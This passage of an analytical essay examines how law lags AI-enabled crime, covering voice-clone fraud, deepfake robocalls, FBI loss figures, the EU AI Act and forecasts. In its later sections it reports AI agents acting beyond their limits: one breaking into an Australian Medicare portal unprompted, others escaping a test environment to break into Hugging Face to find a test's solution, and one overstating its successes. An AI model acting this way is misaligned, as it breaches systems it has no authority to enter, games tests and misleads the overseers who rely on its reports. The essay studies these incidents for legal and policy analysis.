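Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Congress created the second crime in 2004, and it carries a fixed two-year term, about half his sentence. The law's definition of identifying information includes a "voice print", although prosecutors could have relied on the streamer's name alone. The AI recording made the lie more convincing, but Sanchez would have committed the same crimes if he had used a good human impression of the voice.

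Laws that predate AI also covered forged documents. The website OnlyFake used AI to produce pictures of false identity documents, and a federal judge in Manhattan recently sentenced its Ukrainian developer to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

Existing offences fit AI-enabled crime less well when the criminal isn't after money. In January 2024, a recording in which a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist remarks spread around his school. Police concluded that the athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had cloned the principal's voice after a dispute over Darien's job. The principal received threats and needed police protection. In April 2025, Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting the operation of a school and received four months in jail. That offence describes the disruption well enough but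 not the harm to the principal.

Some American states have passed targeted laws. In July 2025, for example, Pennsylvania made it a felony to use a forged digital likeness to defraud someone. Such laws can raise the penalty or make the crime easier to prove, but they can't be enforced against a caller whom nobody can identify.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to stay at home and save their vote for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

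On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the 1991 robocall law, so callers would need a person's consent before using one. The ruling came 18 days after the calls, the shortest positive statute lag for any of the technologies, old or new.

There are two reasons to treat that figure with caution. The commission had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, before the scandal broke. The ruling also interpreted a 32-year-old law. If that law covered AI voices all along, as the commission said, the calls were already illegal and the ruling only made that clear. New Hampshire passed its own law against fraudulent deepfakes later in 2024, so the lag is under a year even if the ruling doesn't count.

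The ruling has carried less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in a different case that federal trial courts don't have to follow the commission's interpretation of the 1991 law. A judge could now decide independently what "artificial" means, though a computer-generated voice would very likely qualify.

The authorities punished those behind the calls under other rules. In August 2024 Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls and vouched for the false number they displayed, agreed to pay $1 million. In September the commission fined Kramer $6 million under the 2010 law on false caller identification, and he said he wouldn't pay.

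New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. His lawyers argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national Democratic Party hadn't recognised it. None of these penalties was based on the quickest rule in this history, and Kramer, the main culprit, has received no criminal punishment.

### AI-assisted intrusion

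Breaking into computers was already a crime almost everywhere, so using AI to do it left no obvious gap in the law. It is hard to establish when criminals began using AI for this, because victims can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote the code.

The earliest conviction with clear dates is from Japan. In March 2023 Ryuki Hayashi of Kawasaki, who had no professional computing experience, used several AI chatbots to help create a program resembling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He said he wanted to make money, but there is no sign that he attacked anyone. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave him a suspended sentence of three years under a 2011 law against creating computer viruses. The law doesn't mention AI, but it applied to his case because it bans creating a virus by any method.

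Much of the other evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models, mainly for research, translation and help with code. Microsoft had found no significant attack that relied on the models.

Two reports by the AI company Anthropic in 2025 described attackers using AI much more extensively. The first, published in August, described a criminal who used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then to write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. The second, published in November, described a spying campaign against about thirty targets by a group that Anthropic believed was working for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the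 work and that the attackers got into a small number of the targets. The AI also overstated its successes, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

The date of the first recorded case therefore depends on how much of the work AI must do. It is 2023, in Japan, if help with writing code is enough, and 2025 if the AI system must carry out most of the intrusion.

These reports are useful but hard to check. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and some security researchers complained that it had released too little technical evidence for others to confirm the November report. A company also sees only the misuse of its own products, so criminals who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't appear in its reports. Neither report announced any arrests. Anthropic's immediate response was to close the accounts, which a company can do in hours without any new law.

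### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the latest official American figures on crimes reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about 1,009,000 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (about 2%) were "AI related". Those complainants lost $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. This was the first year the bureau published such a count (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026).

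| Type of crime | AI-related losses, 2025 | All losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier) | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million |
| Ransomware | None reported | $32 million |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, even without evidence that the criminal used it.

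This can make the figure too low, because a victim who never suspected a cloned voice won't mention one. It can also make the figure too high. A common investment fraud promises huge profits from an "AI trading" program that doesn't exist, and its victims would naturally mention AI even if a person wrote every message. Since investment fraud makes up about 70% of the AI-related losses, the error could be large.

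The FBI contrasts the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud altogether, and takes the gap as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The gap would be just as large if most of these frauds used no AI, so it can't prove this. Many victims probably are unaware of AI's role, but the evidence would have to come from seized equipment or the fraudsters themselves.

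The count is almost useless for measuring how often AI is used in intrusions. Only 16 ransomware complaints and 42 about other malware referred to AI. Victims of an intrusion see the damage but not the tools used, and some companies report directly to an FBI office instead of the complaint centre.

Reported losses from cloned-voice "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, were also small, at just over $5 million. Arup lost about five times as much in one fraud. The series covers only one year, so it cannot yet show a fall in AI-enabled crime. The 2026 figures are the earliest that could show a one-year change.

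### The EU AI Act as an advance rule

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before some kinds of AI misuse had been recorded. Much of the Act is about product safety and discrimination, but parts of it bear on crime. Some of those parts came before the misuse they address, and others came after.

The EU adopted its rule on labelling more than six years after the first deepfakes. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has generally had to disclose it, and AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. A fraudster won't label a fake video, but the marks could still help because the company's system adds them automatically, much as some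 colour copiers did. They won't help if the fraudster removes the marks or uses a system whose maker ignores the rule.

The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are a stronger example of regulation that came before misuse. Companies that make these models must assess and reduce serious risks, including large cyberattacks, according to the EU's accompanying code of practice. The EU adopted these duties about a year before the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025. They came before intrusions carried out mostly by AI, but not before malware written with its help. However, they began to apply only in August 2025, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

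The Act also banned eight practices, including AI that uses subliminal techniques to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions. No well-documented crime of that kind seems to have preceded the ban. If none follows, researchers will have no first case from which to measure a lag, and they won't be able to tell whether the ban prevented the misuse or nobody would have tried it.

Nudification was not among the eight banned practices, although DeepNude was five years old and newspapers around the world had covered the Spanish case. So the EU banned a largely hypothetical misuse but missed one that was already hurting children. The list did make the omission easier to correct, because the Act requires the Commission to review the banned practices regularly, and in 2026 legislators could add two more with regulators and fines already in place.

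Rules that are adopted early can still be delayed. The same regulation that banned nudification postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The EU blamed delays in writing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

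## What the record predicts for AI-enabled crime

People who use the older cases to forecast AI-enabled crime are making an argument with three premises:

1. AI resembles the earlier technologies in the ways that matter for crime and law.
2. Whatever shortened the lags in the past can still shorten them.
3. A longer lag means more harm.
4. So the old lags are a rough guide to the new ones, and a government that shortens them will reduce the harm.

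Branwen reasoned similarly in 2013, inferring from a few past lags in regulation that AI would go half a decade without political control. Each premise is plausible but only partly true.

### Does AI resemble the older cases?

Most AI-enabled crime so far is an old crime committed with a new tool. A fraudster who uses a cloned voice is impersonating someone, as Robert Danks did by telephone in 1883, but more convincingly. Dickinson writes that "fraud is still fraud," and American prosecutors have convicted people who used AI under identity theft and money laundering laws that do not mention AI.

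AI's resemblance to the older cases doesn't narrow the forecast much, because their statute lags ranged from minus 20 years to 135. The order of events is more useful than the length of the lags. When misuse came before a targeted law, a conviction usually came before the law too, and a lasting fall in the crime came last, if at all.

Even the order can vary. An American regulator ruled on AI robocalls months before anyone paid a penalty for them. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, which sets out a framework for how opportunities for crime change, states that an act must be known and prevalent before the law can make it a crime. The forged money orders showed that this isn't always true, but legislators do usually wait until an act is known and prevalent.

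### Do the causes of short lags still operate?

Legislators act faster when they already have a draft, and they have plenty of drafts on AI. Members of the US Congress proposed more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, according to a count that Dickinson cites. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was first introduced in that Congress. Scandals also still prompt legislation, as the European ban on nudification apps showed.

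AI-enabled crime has fewer organised victims than earlier technology-enabled crimes did. The British Post Office and the American car insurers had lawyers, money and a direct interest in getting new offences created. Teenagers depicted in fake nudes have none of these, and a company that loses millions to an AI impersonation of an executive may prefer to keep quiet about it.

In past cases, crime fell mainly because a small number of manufacturers could change the product. A few companies run the most capable AI models on their own computers, so they can close an account or add a filter within hours. Neither measure works on a model that people have already downloaded. This kind of remedy is therefore available for the leading companies' products but not for many other models.

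### Does the lag matter for harm?

A long control lag matters by definition, because people are still becoming victims. A long statute lag may not matter as much, since some of the older laws seem to have done little to reduce crime. A British law against voice-cloning fraud passed in 2018 would not have helped investigators find whoever defrauded the energy firm in 2019. A quick statute reduces harm mainly when prosecutors have a suspect but no offence to charge, or when it makes a manufacturer change its product. The third premise should therefore say that a late law does the most harm when the crime continued because the law was missing.

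### Cheaper attempts and models that nobody can recall

AI is getting cheaper much faster than telephone calls ever did. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the same performance would fall about 25-fold in the 15 months Virginia took to pass its deepfake law.

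*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the yearly fall in cost, from about threefold on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. At the threefold rate, the cost would fall only about fourfold during Virginia's 15 months.

AI is also only part of the cost of a fraud. Suppose an attempt costs a dollar, with 30 cents going to AI and 70 cents to phone numbers, bank accounts and people to collect the money. If the price of AI falls 25-fold, the attempt still costs 71 cents. Cheaper AI makes a much bigger difference when it replaces labour, as it could in pig-butchering scams, where scammers court their victims at length. Bank accounts may remain a good place to stop fraud even if AI makes deception very cheap.

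Openly released models are a bigger departure from the past. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a home graphics card trailed the most capable models by a year or less. If that still holds, a new ability would reach people's own computers before a legislature that took 15 months could respond to it. Epoch measured performance on general benchmarks, though, and the gap in skill at fraud or hacking could be longer or shorter.

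Unlike old cars, which are eventually scrapped, a model file doesn't wear out, and anyone can copy it. A criminal who has downloaded a model also has good reason to refuse the kind of software update that Hyundai and Kia owners had good reason to accept.

Still, the extortionist Anthropic described in August 2025 used the company's coding agent even though free models were available. As long as the best models are also the most useful for crime, some criminals will keep using products that a company can monitor and shut off.

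AI changes cross-border crime only in degree. Onel de Guzman was beyond the reach of American courts in 2000, and so were most of the callers in Ahmedabad in 2016. AI lets such people speak any language in a convincing accent, which gives them more potential victims but leaves the legal problem the same. Countries have not agreed on a common response. *Cybercrime and Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of international work on the subject, expressed doubt that they would soon agree even on civil liability for AI.

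### The Medicare portal breach

People committed every crime in the older record, but in June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone telling it to.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it got the server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

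OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running the portal uses for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Australia might never have learned of the breach if the company had not searched its own records and admitted it.

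Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes other such incidents. In July OpenAI reported that an agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported three intrusions by its own models. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been given a test to solve and concluded that the company would have the solution.

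Under the definition used for the older cases, the Medicare breach was an accident, not misuse, because no person used the agent to break in. But the agency still found an intruder in its computer, as it would have if a person had hacked in, and calling the breach an accident doesn't settle who should be held responsible.

#### What can a law that requires intent do?

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authority, but a prosecutor must prove that a person intended the access. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent isn't a legal person, so the law can't attribute intent to it. The prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI or somebody who worked there intended the access.

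Robert Morris's conviction is little help as a precedent because he intended to gain access, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI did. Australian federal law lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture tolerated lawbreaking. But a program is not an employee, and the prosecutor would still have to prove a criminal act by someone the company is legally responsible for.

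Laws requiring intent are still useful against a person who tells an agent to break in, as most criminals who use one probably will. These laws may also cover more cases over time, because after the incidents of 2026, a company that lets an unprotected agent onto the internet can hardly say it never imagined a break-in. But foreseeing a break-in isn't the same as intending one, so this would help a prosecutor only where recklessness is enough to convict.

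Civil law is more flexible, as Dickinson's misprinted telephone directory shows. But the direct harm in this case was small, and nobody has much reason to sue.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be charged (Associated Press, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). Asked in November whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. *Australien prüft Strafrecht für unsichere KI-Modelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that the federal police had received no formal complaint and were not investigating, but it gets the month of the breach wrong.

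#### An offence of failing to prevent harm

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that official procedures suited malicious attacks but not incidents of this kind, and concluded that more incidents were likely. One of its 18 recommendations was to consider reforming the criminal law. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the options include an offence for a company whose AI model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

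Britain's Bribery Act 2010 has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent bribery. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) points out in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* that the Australian idea goes further. The British offence requires that somebody committed bribery, whereas the Australian one would require only a harmful act by the model.

This solves the problem of intent but leaves room to argue about what is reasonable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says the break-ins could easily have been stopped, for example by disconnecting the computer from the internet. If he is right, a jury would find the question easy. It is harder when an agent needs the internet to do its job. Avinash Singh, a lawyer quoted in Taylor's *Humans or robots?* (2026), questions whether criminal law is equipped for behaviour that a company may not be able to predict.

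The older record gives some support to this kind of law because, like the immobiliser rules, it applies to the company that can change the product. In most telegraph and telephone frauds, the police knew what the offence was but could not identify a suspect. In the Australian case, the company is known and wealthy and wants to keep doing business in the country, but no existing offence clearly applies. Legislators can define an offence more easily than police can find an anonymous caller. The law would not help against an agent that a stranger runs abroad on a downloaded model.

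The Australian government has accepted the recommendations but has not yet imposed any new duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). It plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The European Union's rules for the makers of the most capable models began to apply ten months before the breach, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If all rules count, regulation preceded the first recorded break-in of this kind, though not in the country where it happened.

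### How a forecast from 2020 has done

In 2020, researchers at University College London (UCL) listed 20 ways criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. They brought together 31 experts to rank these by harm, profit to criminals, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop. The researchers wanted policymakers to act before new "crime harvests" occurred (UCL, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*, 2020).

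The forecast runs until 2035, so any score today is interim. The table covers all six crimes that the experts placed in the top group and four that they ranked lower.

| Crime | Concern in 2020 | What had happened by December 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked audio and video | Highest | Frauds of up to $25 million; widespread sexual deepfakes | Right |
| Tailored phishing messages | High | Probably common, but victims can seldom tell | Half right |
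| Large-scale blackmail | High | One criminal used AI to extort at least 17 organisations | Half right |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No well-documented attack | Wrong |
| Disrupting systems run by AI | High | No well-documented major crime | Wrong |
| Fake news written by AI | High | Widespread, but seldom a crime | Not scored |
| Fraudulent products sold as "AI" | Medium | "AI trading" frauds, perhaps a large share of the FBI's AI-related losses | Ranked too low |
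| Cyberattacks using machine learning | Medium | AI did most of the work in a spying campaign in 2025 | Ranked too low |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | James Strahler harassed several women with AI-generated pictures | Ranked too low |
| Small burglar robots | Low | No well-documented burglary | Right |

In the top group, that is two points out of five. The evidence is uneven even for the good scores. Few of the reported deepfake cases have been proved, so Maras writes that criminals have "supposedly" used deepfakes in several cybercrimes, including real estate fraud.

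The experts were right to put faked audio and video first, but anyone who predicted more of what had already happened would have done the same. Reddit users had been posting deepfakes since 2017, and the energy firm lost its money in 2019. The two predictions that clearly failed both required criminals to attack or take over machines that were still rare.

The list also had no separate entry for sexual images, although the first deepfakes were pornographic. The experts ranked stalking low because it could not operate at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*. Strahler's case casts doubt on that reasoning. Offenders like him also make little or no money, so a ranking that weighs profit tends to underrate their crimes.

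No entry described an AI agent that breaks into a computer when no criminal is using the agent. *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, an academic literature review from about the same time, came closer. It treated AI as a source of "autonomous smart agency" and named liability as one of the problems this raises.

### What to expect by the end of 2028

UCL's experience suggests that forecasts should stay close to crimes already recorded. The forecasts below do, and each has a date for checking it. The probabilities are rough judgements based on the older cases.

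| Expectation | Check | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud that old law covers** | | |
| The FBI reports more than $893 million in AI-related losses for 2026 | Mid-2027 | 90% |
| Britain still has no statute specifically against fraud with cloned voices | End of 2028 | 85% |
| **Content that old law covers badly** | | |
| At least one EU country misses the June 2027 deadline for criminalising sexual deepfakes | July 2027 | 90% |
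| At least five of the ten most popular nudification sites are still accessible in the EU | 2 December 2027 | 65% |
| The Internet Watch Foundation finds more AI-generated abuse videos in 2027 than the 3,440 it found in 2025 | Mid-2028 | 90% |
| **Intrusion by an agent acting on its own** | | |
| Another government announces that such an agent broke into its systems | End of 2027 | 80% |
| Australia passes binding safety duties for leading AI companies | End of 2027 | 60% |
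| Australia has a "failure to prevent" offence in force | End of 2028 | 35% |
| A court anywhere convicts a company over a break-in that no person intended | End of 2028 | 5% |

The FBI's figure for AI-enabled fraud will probably rise even if the fraud itself doesn't, because more victims will think to mention AI. Britain left telephone swindles to general law for well over a century, and prosecutors have shown no need for a special law on cloned voices.

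For illegal content, the sellers most willing to break the law will probably be the last to obey it, as they were in telemarketing. The figure for nudification sites is only 65% because regulators can pressure payment companies and internet providers, and because a list of ten popular sites changes quickly.

Australia seems likely to impose general duties because the government has announced legislation, accepted the review and been publicly embarrassed. A new criminal offence is less likely, since the review asked officials only to consider one. If Parliament passes the duties by the end of 2027, the law will follow the breach by about 18 months, close to the time Virginia took to legislate on deepfakes. For anyone to be convicted over an unintended break-in within two years, an offence covering such break-ins would have to come into force and another serious breach would have to follow.

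#### How would the three views explain the results?

If fraudsters keep going to prison under old laws, Dickinson can fairly claim success. Those who think law follows misuse will reply that losses rose anyway. Both could be right, because convicting some fraudsters does very little to stop callers nobody can find.

An Australian offence in 2028, two years after the breach, would fit the view that law follows misuse. Dickinson would probably see it as legislation driven by fear, and think ordinary negligence law could have dealt with the problem with less risk of deterring useful research. Jones would compare Australia, which is considering prosecution, with Europe, which has fines, and note that the same agents could have broken into computers in either place.

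If Australia passes no law, defenders of the view that law follows misuse can say that the lag is still running. They could say so forever, which is a weakness, so they should set a limit in advance. The median lag for the older technologies, sixteen years, is too long for something that changes this fast. Five years after the breach, in June 2031, would be a fairer test. If governments have still written no targeted law by then and such break-ins have become rare because companies controlled their agents, autonomous intrusion would count as a case that needed no special law.

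Dickinson's view would be hard to defend if serious break-ins continued and courts kept finding that no general rule, civil or criminal, made anyone responsible. The view that there is no fixed order is the hardest to disprove because it predicts little. It would look weaker if many countries with different legal traditions created nearly the same offence, in the same order, after the same kind of incident.
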